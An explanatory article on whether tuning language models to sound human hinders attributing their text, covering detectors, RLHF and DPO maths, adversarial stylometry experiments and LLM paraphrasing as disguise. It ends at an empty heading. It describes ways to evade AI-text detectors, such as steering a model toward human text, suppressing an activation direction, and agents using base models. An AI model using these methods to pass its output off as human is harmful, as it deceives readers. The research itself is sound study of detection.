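# Does training language models to sound human make their text harder to attribute?

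## What does it mean to attribute a text to an AI model?

Authorship attribution means inferring a text's source, either from the text itself or from evidence around it. For most of the field's history, the candidates were people. Scholars compared disputed essays with the known work of possible authors, and forensic linguists did the same with threats and suicide notes. The candidates now include large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have trained nearly every public chatbot to give answers that people find more agreeable, and they have trained some models to write more like people. Whether such training hides where a text came from depends a good deal on which question about its origin one asks.

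Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints a 26-word answer from Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. It begins "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006," then says that Bush served two terms and gives their dates. Suppose a teacher finds this answer in a pupil's homework. The teacher may want to know only whether a machine or a person wrote it, which is *detection*, the narrowest attribution task. *Model attribution* means deciding which model produced it, or even, as *Every Step Counts* (2025) defines the task, which version of a model. Attribution can also mean identifying the person behind the text, who may be the pupil or an older sister who typed the question into a chatbot, or the account, held with some company, in which the answer first appeared. If the pupil reworded half of the answer, neither "human" nor "machine"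 describes its source well, and Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, treat such co-authored text as a separate and harder problem.

These questions can have unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, linked to a Russian-origin network named Rybar, whose operator sometimes generated short social media comments in batches. X and Telegram accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world then posted them. A perfect model attribution method would identify ChatGPT as the source of each comment but would not identify the operator.

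### Where the evidence comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing from those probabilities. A *zero-shot detector* runs a finished text through a similar model and measures how predictable each token was. The theory is that machine text keeps to the likelier choices. The detector is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), from a company that sells a competing kind of detector, points out that the Declaration of Independence scores as machine-written because it appeared so often in models' training data that every word is predictable.

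Writing habits are a second source of evidence, and *stylometry* is the study of authorship through them. Wang (2023) gives a small demonstration in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, using 17 human authors and about 6,500 words by each. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of function words such as "is" and "that" ranked the true author of a withheld sample first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. *Trained detectors* apply the same idea to machines, but learn the distinguishing habits from labelled human and machine texts. Wang reports that attributing a text to a human author usually requires several hundred words of that text and several thousand from each candidate, so 26 words about George Bush are unlikely to provide much evidence.

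A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that an operator adds to a model's word choices using a secret key. Anyone with the key can test a text for the pattern. Unlike a model's habits, which are by-products of training, a watermark is present only if the operator chose to add it.

Finally, attribution can rely on records kept outside the text. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, discusses the first known US federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. An undercover agent had learned some of a suspect's prompts and ChatGPT's responses, and the government used them to ask the company for details of the account. The wording was used to search for records, and the style of the prose did not affect the result.

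Training for a more human style acts directly on token probabilities and on habits. It does nothing to a company's logs.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a score, with a higher score meaning that the text is more likely to be machine-written. The most common measure of how well these scores separate machine text from human text is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If three machine texts score 9, 8 and 4, and three human texts score 7, 3 and 2, the machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

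AUROC can be misleading because it averages over very different kinds of mistakes. Suppose one detector scores 95% of machine texts above every human text and the other 5% below every human text. A second detector scores 5% of human texts above every machine text and the rest below every machine text. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If a school tolerates false flags on at most 1% of human-written essays, the first detector will catch 95% of machine texts. The second will catch none, because any threshold that keeps false flags within that limit is higher than every machine text's score.

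The *true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate* shows this difference. It is the share of machine texts a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only a set share of human texts, often 1%. This is the figure to look at for anyone who might have to act on the result. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 come from a machine, with a detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It flags 90 machine essays and 18 human ones, so one accusation in six is false. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays come from a machine, the same detector flags 9 of those and about 20 human ones, so most of the accusations are false. Aerts calls 98% accuracy "egregiously bad" for this work, since it means an error in one document out of 50. The company has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

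### How a model acquires its style

A *base model* is the product of the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In an example from Lambert, the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with what read like scraps of web pages, covering Jeb Bush, an executive order, the rights of plant breeders and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was built from the same base model, gave a tidy answer about two terms in office.

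*Post-training* lies between the two. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference tuning* comes next, and Lambert describes it as "largely about *style* of language". Many recipes now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The classic form of preference tuning is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual steps. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, in such a way that the gap between two scores predicts the choice: if one answer scores higher by an amount *d*, people should pick it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)). A gap of 0 means an even split, and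 a gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from a collection 𝒟, *y* is an answer, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reward model's score is *r*(*x*,*y*), and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and the answers of the model in training, so the left-hand term is the expected reward. π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the answers of the model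 in training. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the model in training favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

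In the best possible tuned model, π\*, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then divided by *Z*(*x*). *Z*(*x*) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, divide this formula's solution for one answer by its solution for another. *Z* cancels, and the new odds equal the old odds times exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the starting model answers a question plainly 90% of the time and in a polished way 10% of the time, and that the polished answer scores higher by 1, which means people pick it over the plain one 73% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the polished answer 23% of the time. With β at 0.25 it does so 86% of the time, and with β at 0.1, over 99.9%. People's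 moderate preference has become a nearly fixed habit in the model. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times likelier than the other. Real training may not reach the exact optimum, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had in the starting model. This matters for attribution because the ideal solution preserves any of that model's quirks that don't affect the reward.

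*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. Training can therefore work directly on pairs. Write *s*(*y*) for β log(π_θ/π_ref), the score that the model in training implicitly gives to answer *y*. DPO then minimises the average of

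$$\log\big(1+\exp(s(y_l)-s(y_w))\big)$$

where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* is the rejected one. Each step makes the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

This loss can be used even if no one has compared the two answers. A developer can always label a human-written text as preferred and a machine-written text as rejected, and the same procedure will then push the model towards human text and away from its own.

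### Preferred, taken for human, or distributed as human

So "training a model to sound human" is ambiguous. It could mean training towards text that people prefer, text that people take for human, or text that matches the distribution of human writing, with each habit as frequent as it is among people. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the example of the plain and polished answers shows why the differences matter.

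Suppose the starting model matches human frequencies, and people write the polished version one time in ten. A model whose text has the same distribution as human writing will also write it 10% of the time. Tuning on people's preferences, with β at 0.25, raises that to 86%. The effect of training a model to pass for human depends on what readers believe. If they think polish is a sign of machine writing, the model stops producing the polished version, even though a tenth of human answers have it. No single answer is enough to identify either tuned model, since people write both versions. But a page of prose contains hundreds of such choices, and a detector can combine the evidence from all of them.

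There is reason to think that the targets differ in practice too. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, note that developers select post-training data for helpful, polished and structured responses, a much narrower range than people's writing as a whole. Preference data also seems to favour familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias in the work that *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews. If so, tuning on preferences should make text more predictable, and zero-shot detectors measure predictability.

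Readers can also like a text that doesn't pass for human. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgments of readers with graduate training in creative writing and college-educated general readers. When the AI text came from prompting alone, the trained writers liked a passage less the more strongly a detector marked it as AI. Detectability did not make the general readers like a text less, so tuning a model to their taste would not have discouraged the features that mark its text as AI.

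A text can lack every feature that a judge associates with machines and still differ measurably from what people write. The clearest example is *Represented but misread* (2026), in which language models, not people, judged students' group chats and AI imitations of them. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI authorship. But the AI messages relied more on verbs than the students' did and used a more varied vocabulary, so the judges got the direction of the evidence wrong. One possible explanation, which the study's data could not test directly, is that the judges relied on an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate, which was true of earlier assistants but not of current models imitating a group chat.

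## What happens to attribution when people disguise their writing style?

Researchers in *adversarial stylometry* were asking people to hide their writing style years before anyone tuned a language model to write like a person. Their work gives some idea of how fragile stylistic evidence is. It also produced tests for whether a disguise succeeds, most of which can be adapted to language models.

### A fixed list of suspects

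Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, imagine that Alice, an employee at a firm of about 100 people, publishes an anonymous letter about abuses there. Her boss, Bob, is sure an employee wrote it. He collects 6,500 words of reports and emails from each employee and looks for the closest match to the letter's style. This is *closed-set attribution*, in which the analyst has samples from every candidate and assumes that one of them wrote the text. *Authorship Clustering 2016*, a task description from the PAN text forensics competitions, calls this the most common way to test attribution methods and mentions the criticism that it may be unreasonably easy.

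A typical method first cuts each candidate's writing into passages of about 500 words and turns each passage into a list of numbers. The list Brennan and colleagues relied on most, Writeprints-Static, has 557 entries. Of these, 403 are frequencies of function words, and the rest cover features such as letters, common letter pairs, punctuation and parts of speech. Each passage becomes a point in 557-dimensional space. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then learns boundaries that separate one author's points from another's, and it assigns the questioned letter to the author on whose side the letter's point falls. The classifier always picks one of the candidates, so if a former employee wrote the letter, Bob's software will still pick one of his current staff.

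Small changes to a text can be enough to change which author it is attributed to. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier work on the Federalist Papers, the 18th-century essays whose disputed authorship is the field's classic case. In that work, fourteen changes per 1,000 words shifted the attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. However, the researchers altered only the measured word frequencies and did not produce a readable text with those changes.

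### The 2012 experiment

Brennan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could do this with real prose. They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. The job took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus a two-dollar bonus for careful work.

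In the *obfuscation* condition, the writers described their neighbourhood to a stranger, as if for a college application, and tried to hide their identity without any advice on how to do it. In the *imitation* condition, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then described their own day in the third person, in McCarthy's style.

The support vector machine attributed over 80% of passages from the writers' existing work to the right author, even with 40 candidates, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. A method based on each author's choice among synonyms also did well. The accuracy of a neural network using only nine simple measurements, such as sentence length and readability, fell from 63% to 25% as the list of candidates grew. On the obfuscated essays, the synonym method and the neural network did about as well as guessing, and the support vector machine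 did only somewhat better. Imitation reduced accuracy at least as much. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, some methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The support vector machine was generally about half as likely to make that mistake.

These writers had no training in stylometry. Many said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down", and their words and sentences were indeed shorter in both conditions.

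The third condition required no effort from the writer because software translated passages from English into German, Japanese or both, and back again. Brennan and colleagues tested this on a separate, smaller collection by 12 authors, and it was much less effective than the other two conditions. The synonym method correctly attributed 84.5% of the original passages and 84.8% of those that Google Translate had taken to Japanese and back. The accuracy of two other classifiers fell from about 65% to about 45%. Translation also damaged the text. After passing through German and Japanese, a McCarthy line about the things you put into your head staying there forever began "You are dead, that there always is set". Brennan and colleagues concluded that translation wasn't a reliable disguise.

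### What the corpus can show

The texts by the 45 writers became the Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, which later researchers have used repeatedly. Unusually, it contains both ordinary and deliberately disguised writing by the same people. That is enough to show that an attribution method trained on someone's ordinary writing can fail badly on an essay in which that person disguised their style.

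The study can't show how much of the failure the disguise caused, because nobody wrote the neighbourhood essay in their normal style. The ordinary writing was scholarly and the new essays were personal, so subject and genre changed along with style. The original accuracy figures came from tenfold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on nine tenths of the existing passages, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every passage has been tested. Since the researchers had cut longer documents into pieces, the classifier could be trained on one passage from a school essay and tested on another, which it could match by topic.

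The corpus is also poorly suited to comparing obfuscation with imitation, because every obfuscated essay is about a neighbourhood, every imitation is about a day, and all the writers did the obfuscation first.

### Adding a control group

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, first repeated the analysis on the original texts and got the same collapse in accuracy. They then repeated the experiment with 65 new writers, whose work they had collected in 2019. Every writer wrote the neighbourhood essay. The researchers randomly assigned each one to receive instructions to obfuscate their style, instructions to imitate McCarthy, or no instructions about style (the control group). They also ran the control group's essays through Google Translate.

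The table gives the percentage of essays that the support vector machine attributed to the right author.

| Treatment of the essay | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 48.9 | 36.6 | 32.3 |
| Translation through German and Japanese | 39.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Translation through German | 38.9 | 26.5 | 23.6 |
| Translation through Japanese | 34.8 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
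| Imitation of McCarthy | 34.5 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Obfuscation | 29.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the original claim. With 20 candidates, the classifier identified only 30% of the control essays, whose writers hadn't disguised their style. In the original corpus, it had identified 82% of passages with 40 candidates, when the test and training passages came from the same body of work. The writers were different people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that the change of task probably caused much of the 2012 collapse in accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original experiment overstated the effect of disguise. It also overstated how well Bob can identify writers. If Alice's open letter differs from her work emails as much as these essays differed from the writers' formal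 work, Bob's software will name the wrong person about seven times in ten, even with only 20 suspects.

Disguise still removed much of the classifier's advantage over guessing. With ten candidates, that advantage was 26.6 percentage points on the control essays. Obfuscation eliminated 22.6 of those points, or 85%. Imitation eliminated 57% of the advantage, and translation through Japanese eliminated 49%.

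Obfuscation therefore hid authorship better than imitation did, whereas the same classifier gave the opposite result in 2012. Wang and colleagues suggest that the writers may have differed in skill, or that McCarthy's style may suit a description of one's day better than one of one's street. Which strategy works better is probably the least certain part of the result, because each row is based on 17 to 27 writers. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of candidates at each size, but those draws reuse the same few people.

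The translation result also looks like a reversal. Google had replaced its older statistical system with a neural one in 2016, and this time most sentences kept their meaning and some were unchanged. One writer's misspelling "optomistic" remained after translation into German and back, so translation can leave habitual misspellings that help identify a writer. Wang and colleagues still found translation less effective overall than disguise by hand, and recommend re-examining it along with its obvious successor, paraphrasing by a language model.

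### Testing an obfuscator

Rewriting by hand is slow, so researchers have built software to do it. PAN's *Author Masking* judges these programs by three criteria. A program is *safe* if forensic analysis of its output doesn't reveal the original author, *sound* if the output keeps the original meaning, and *sensible* if the output reads naturally and doesn't attract attention. A program that changes nothing is perfectly sound and sensible but not safe.

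Hiding an author while keeping the text readable and its meaning intact turned out to be hard. In *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues tested seven obfuscators against 44 programs for *authorship verification*, which decide whether two texts have the same author. An obfuscator earned points each time it turned a correct "same author" into "different authors", with more points for fooling a good verifier and for hiding an author whom most verifiers could recognise. The safest obfuscator earned about 43% of the possible points. Its output was fairly readable, but a human assessor judged that it had failed to keep the original meaning. The least safe obfuscator made few changes and produced the most readable output. The results show a clear trade-off between safety and quality, though the quality grades are rough because the assessor closely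 examined only three texts per obfuscator.

Whether a disguise works also depends on which attribution program is used. Many obfuscators change some words, check whether an internal attribution program still recognises the author, and try again. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, point out that a text that fools this internal program often fails to fool a different one, since the two may rely on different writing habits. They replaced the internal program with a group of ten classifiers, each trained on a random selection of features. The resulting disguises fooled unfamiliar programs 1.7 to 2.1 times as often as disguises tuned against a single classifier, but were somewhat less similar to the original text. Claims that attribution "fails" therefore need to specify the method.

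A fourth test is *stealth*, or whether an analyst can tell that someone has disguised the text. PAN's third test also requires the text to be inconspicuous, but a human reader judges that. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) used language models instead. They ran essays and blog posts through three obfuscators and measured how predictable each word was to BERT and GPT-2. The disguised texts were less predictable than the originals because the obfuscators had swapped in words that fitted their context slightly less well. Zero-shot detectors of machine text flag the opposite, prose that is too predictable.

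Classifiers trained on this clue reached an average F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines how many disguised texts a detector catches with how many of the texts it flags are actually disguised, and a perfect score is 1. The average somewhat overstates typical performance, because Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 designs and reported the best one for each of four datasets. The median design scored about 0.72. Error rates also varied widely between obfuscators, averaging 7% for a program that simplifies sentences by rule and 72% for Mutant-X, which searches for the word changes that most disrupt an attribution program.

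Mahmood and colleagues also found that only 243 of the 698 texts that an obfuscator had processed escaped attribution. Those 243 were somewhat easier to spot as disguised, with best scores of 0.95 for essays and 0.83 for blogs, compared with 0.92 and 0.77 for processed texts in general. The same changes that hid the author seem to have made the disguise detectable.

### Seeing through the disguise

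Once Bob knows that software has reworked Alice's letter, he can try to identify the writer by running every employee's emails through the same software and training his classifier on the results. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, tested this approach with 15 bloggers and 100 posts from each. Their classifier identified the author of 76.7% of undisguised posts, but only 50.7% of posts disguised by the rule-based simplifier and 44.3% of those disguised by Mutant-X. Training on a mixture of output from both programs raised accuracy to 63.9% and 69.0%, respectively. Training only on the program that had produced the disguise raised it to 68.6% for the simplifier and 75.7% for Mutant-X, the latter close to the accuracy on undisguised posts.

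Zhai and colleagues summarise the improvement as cutting the damage from 20–30% to 5–10%. Wrong assumptions about the disguise reduced accuracy by up to 20 points, but the classifier still did no worse than one that had never trained on disguised text.

The method works only if the analyst can reproduce the disguise. Bob can download an obfuscator, but he can't apply Alice's own improvised changes to a colleague's emails. Disguising text by hand, though crude, therefore has an advantage against this method.

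### Disguise by language model

Language models made the older trade-off between safety and readability less severe, because they can rewrite a whole passage fluently instead of swapping individual words. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) tested several models against a strong authorship verifier, using passages of roughly 250 tokens. Their best paraphrasing methods turned a correct "same author" verdict into "different authors" in 83% of cases for fan fiction and 92% for celebrities' tweets. A method that did well on one collection could do much worse on the other. One model built for paraphrasing succeeded in 80% of cases for fan fiction but 54% for tweets, though it stayed closer to the originals than most of the other methods.

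Alperin and colleagues also tried impersonation, in which a model rewrites one person's story so that the verifier attributes it to someone else. Across five target authors and two methods, the success rate ranged from 11% to 78%, so some styles were much easier to imitate than others. All these figures come from a single verifier that had not been retrained on paraphrased text. Given what Zhai and colleagues found, they may not hold for a verifier that had been.

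Averages like these can also hide people whom the disguise barely helps. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) studied 25 writers of reviews and blog posts. They trained a separate verifier to recognise each writer, then had two models paraphrase that writer's texts. The verifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.50 with Llama-3.1, a small open model, and to 0.63 with GPT-4. For one film reviewer, Llama's paraphrases lowered the score from 0.99 to zero. Another reviewer's score fell only from 0.98 to 0.84, and a third's stayed at 0.98 after GPT-4's paraphrasing.

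Shokri and colleagues suggest that writers fall into two groups, those who are easy to hide and those who stay recognisable. A statistical test supported that split for Llama but not for GPT-4, and 25 writers is a small sample, but the results clearly varied from writer to writer. This may be partly because the verifiers could use subject matter as well as style. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the subject, so a reviewer who always writes about the same sort of film stays easy to identify. Prompts aimed at each writer's most distinctive habit improved the results and reduced the differences between writers. The experiment didn't measure how well either model preserved meaning, so Llama may have hidden people better by changing their text more.

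Shokri and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, also note that language models tend to leave their own style on whatever they paraphrase. Paraphrasing hides the reviewer's identity, but it may make the text look machine-written. Whether attribution has failed then depends on whether the analyst wants to identify the author or only to know if a person wrote the text.

### Does obfuscation need intent?

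Everyone who disguised a text in these experiments did so intentionally. Brennan and colleagues include this intention in their definition of adversarial stylometry, "applying deception to writing style to affect the outcome of stylometric analysis". *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) makes the role of intention explicit by defining deception as follows. A deceives B if A believes that some claim is false and tries to make B believe it. The claim doesn't have to appear in the text. Alice can write a letter in which every sentence is true, but in a style meant to suggest that somebody else wrote it.

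Under that definition, a developer who tunes a model only to be pleasant to read isn't obfuscating, however hard the model's text becomes to trace. Other definitions don't depend on intention. Alperin and colleagues count a slight change to a text as obfuscation if it keeps the meaning but stops a verifier from correctly matching the text to another. PAN's three tests are also applied only to the resulting text.

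The evidence better supports defining disguise by its effect on attribution than by the writer's intent. Google Translate wasn't designed to hide authors, but passing text through it eliminated up to half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. People in the control group weren't trying to hide either, but they were still much harder to identify than expected from the classifier's accuracy on formal writing. A classifier works from the word frequencies in a text, whatever the writer intended.

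Counting any loss of attribution as obfuscation may be too broad, because changing the topic or writing a poem would then qualify. The remedy is a comparison in which only the suspected cause varies, as Wang and colleagues applied to the 2012 experiment. For training, this means giving the same prompts to a model before and after tuning and running the same attribution method on both sets of answers. Any difference is then an effect of the tuning, whether or not anyone intended it.

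Intent still matters for blame and for what happens after the first success. Someone who wants to stay hidden will try again when a detector improves. Ordinary tuning doesn't create this pressure to evade detection unless developers reward the model for evading a detector or for resembling human text.

The four tests need some adjustment before they fit a tuned model. Safety still applies, as long as one specifies the attribution question and the method. Naturalness applies unchanged, and is often what the training rewards. Preservation of meaning is harder to test, because a tuned model writes a new answer instead of rewriting an old one. The nearest equivalent is to check that its answers to the same prompts are still as correct and useful as they were before tuning.

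Stealth is what differs most between Alice's case and that of a model whose text is supposed to pass for human. Alice can still remain anonymous if Bob detects that software has reworked her letter, because he still has 100 suspects. But if the model's tuning leaves a trace that human writing lacks, anyone who recognises the trace knows that a machine wrote the text.

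## Does ordinary preference tuning make a model's text harder to identify?

The training that turns a base model into an assistant generally makes its text much easier to detect, at least with current detectors, although detection got worse in one small experiment. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from preference tuning and how much from the rest of post-training.

### The same opening, before and after

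Anand and colleagues compared how models continued the same human-written openings before and after post-training. They took 100 openings, each 75 to 100 tokens long, from each of five genres: scientific abstracts, news articles, college essays, short stories from Reddit and opinion pieces from Medium. Each opening had three continuations: the author's own, one by a base model and one by the post-trained version of that model. The researchers kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one, and they screened out base-model text that had degenerated.

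Pangram, the commercial detector that Aerts describes, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, a rival product, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Of the seven detectors in the study, only Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, didn't flag post-trained text more often than base-model text. Anand and colleagues attribute this result to its unreliability, because it also flagged more human text than the better detectors did.

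However, the two versions of each model got somewhat different prompts. The base model received the opening as raw text, with at most a short label such as "The following is a short story." The post-trained model received a chat message that asked for a story on a stated theme and told it how to begin. That request may bring out assistant prose, so the researchers also gave both versions of three models the same raw text. Post-training still raised the detection rate by 50.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Format probably explains much of the gap for some models and very little for others. Even this control is imperfect, since post-trained models write noticeably worse when continuing raw text.

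Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found the same pattern with shorter, single-sentence prompts. For human-written prompts, GPTZero gave continuations from the base version of Llama-3-8B an average 96.7% probability of being human, compared with 30.3% for those from the post-trained version. Pangram's figures were 98.8% and 17.1%. A newer version, Pangram 4, still flags base-model text far less often than assistant text, according to *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026).

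### Overlap with what people have written

Anand and colleagues also used a measure that involves no detector. They assembled a reference collection of roughly 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023 and so from before chatbots had filled the web with their own prose. Then they checked how much of each continuation already existed there, word for word. Their measure, *overlap density*, is

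$$\rho_C(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

where *t* is a text of *N* words, *C* is the collection, and ℓ_i is the length in words of the longest run that starts at word *i* and appears somewhere in *C*. Take the five-word text "the cat sat on quartz", and say that the collection contains "the cat sat on" and the word "quartz" but never "on quartz". The longest runs from each word in turn are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 words long, so the density is 11/5, or 2.2.

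| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

Post-training lowered the overlap in all five domains. Pangram flags base models' text at close to the rate it flags human text, but on the overlap measure, base models are closer to post-trained models than to people in every domain. For college essays, the gap between base and post-trained models is only 14% of the gap between human authors and post-trained models.

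Part of that distance is artificial, because the collection includes some of the sources of the human passages, such as the essay site IvyPanda, and any passage in the collection will match itself. The comparison between the two versions of a model doesn't have this problem, although a base model that reproduces memorized web pages would also score well.

### Where the assistant style comes from

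The formula for the ideal tuned model gives a reason to expect a shift of this kind. A base model learns from human writing how often each kind of text occurs, and tuning raises the frequency of the kinds that raters reward. If raters like long, orderly, polished answers, the tuned model will write them more often than people do.

Raters do seem to have such tastes. Xu and colleagues review earlier work that linked preference tuning to longer answers. They also review a study of LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, which found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold text. Formatting is easy to remove, but preference tuning also changes grammar.

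*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) tested six models on thousands of human texts, from academic articles to film scripts. Each model was given roughly the first 500 words of a text and had to write the next 500. Four of the models were post-trained (two sizes each of GPT-4o and Llama 3) and were instructed to match the style of the passage. The other two were the base versions of the Llama models. The researchers then counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric in each continuation.

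The base models used most of these features at close to human rates. The post-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door behind her", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The GPT-4o models used some words, including "tapestry" and "camaraderie", at more than 100 times the human rate. Larger models were no closer to human habits than smaller ones. The models all had 500 words of a person's prose to copy, so the style isn't just a default for when nobody specifies one.

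*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes similarly noun-heavy prose. Compared with essays that people wrote alone, essays that people wrote with language models had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns.

Differences of this size allow reliable detection if a text is long enough. Suppose tuning raises the share of sentences with a participial clause from 10% to 23%, as the mildest setting did for polished answers in the earlier example. If sentences were independent, the frequency of participial clauses in 40 of the tuned model's sentences would by itself typically favour machine authorship by about 19 to 1. Real sentences aren't independent, which weakens the evidence, but a detector can also use many other features.

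If tuned text differs from human text because it suits raters' tastes, a reward model should work as a detector. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested this in *ReMoDetect* with a small public reward model, which generally scored machine text higher than human text. On short stories, its scores separated GPT-4's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.93.

The average AUROC over stories, news and biomedical text was only 0.79, and at a false positive rate of 1% the reward model detected 17% of machine texts. The gap between human and machine scores was smaller for biomedical writing than for stories or essays, which Lee and colleagues suggest may be because preference training concentrates on everyday text. Further training on labelled human and machine answers raised the average AUROC to 0.98 and the detection rate to 77%. But that version is partly an ordinary trained detector, so the original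 reward model is a fairer test of the theory. Its results suggest that raters' preferences account for some of the difference between human and tuned text, and for more of it in fiction than in biomedicine.

### Removing the trace

Correlations like these don't show whether detectors respond to style or to something else that post-training changes, such as how well a model sticks to its task. To test this, Anand and colleagues identified a single direction in a model's internal activity that distinguished the post-trained version from the base version, and suppressed it while the post-trained model wrote.

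Suppressing the chosen direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 points in seven of 11 models. (The paper's text gives eight, but its table lists seven.) Suppressing random directions in four of the models lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. The researchers had used Pangram's scores to choose the direction, so some of the fall on Pangram reflects that choice. They had not used GPTZero to choose it, and GPTZero's detection rate still fell by 44 to 72 points in those four models.

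The intervention reduced the text's quality somewhat. On five-point scales for fluency and relevance, an AI judge scored the altered text about three quarters of a point below the original on each, and base-model text 1.7 points below it for fluency and 2.8 for relevance. The altered models kept most of their advantage in relevance over the base models, so Pangram had probably been responding more to style than to competence. The average drop may understate the loss in quality, because two of the five models tested for quality were OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, where the intervention lowered Pangram's rate by only about six points. Suppressing one direction doesn't remove whatever makes those two models recognisable.

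### Is it the preference tuning?

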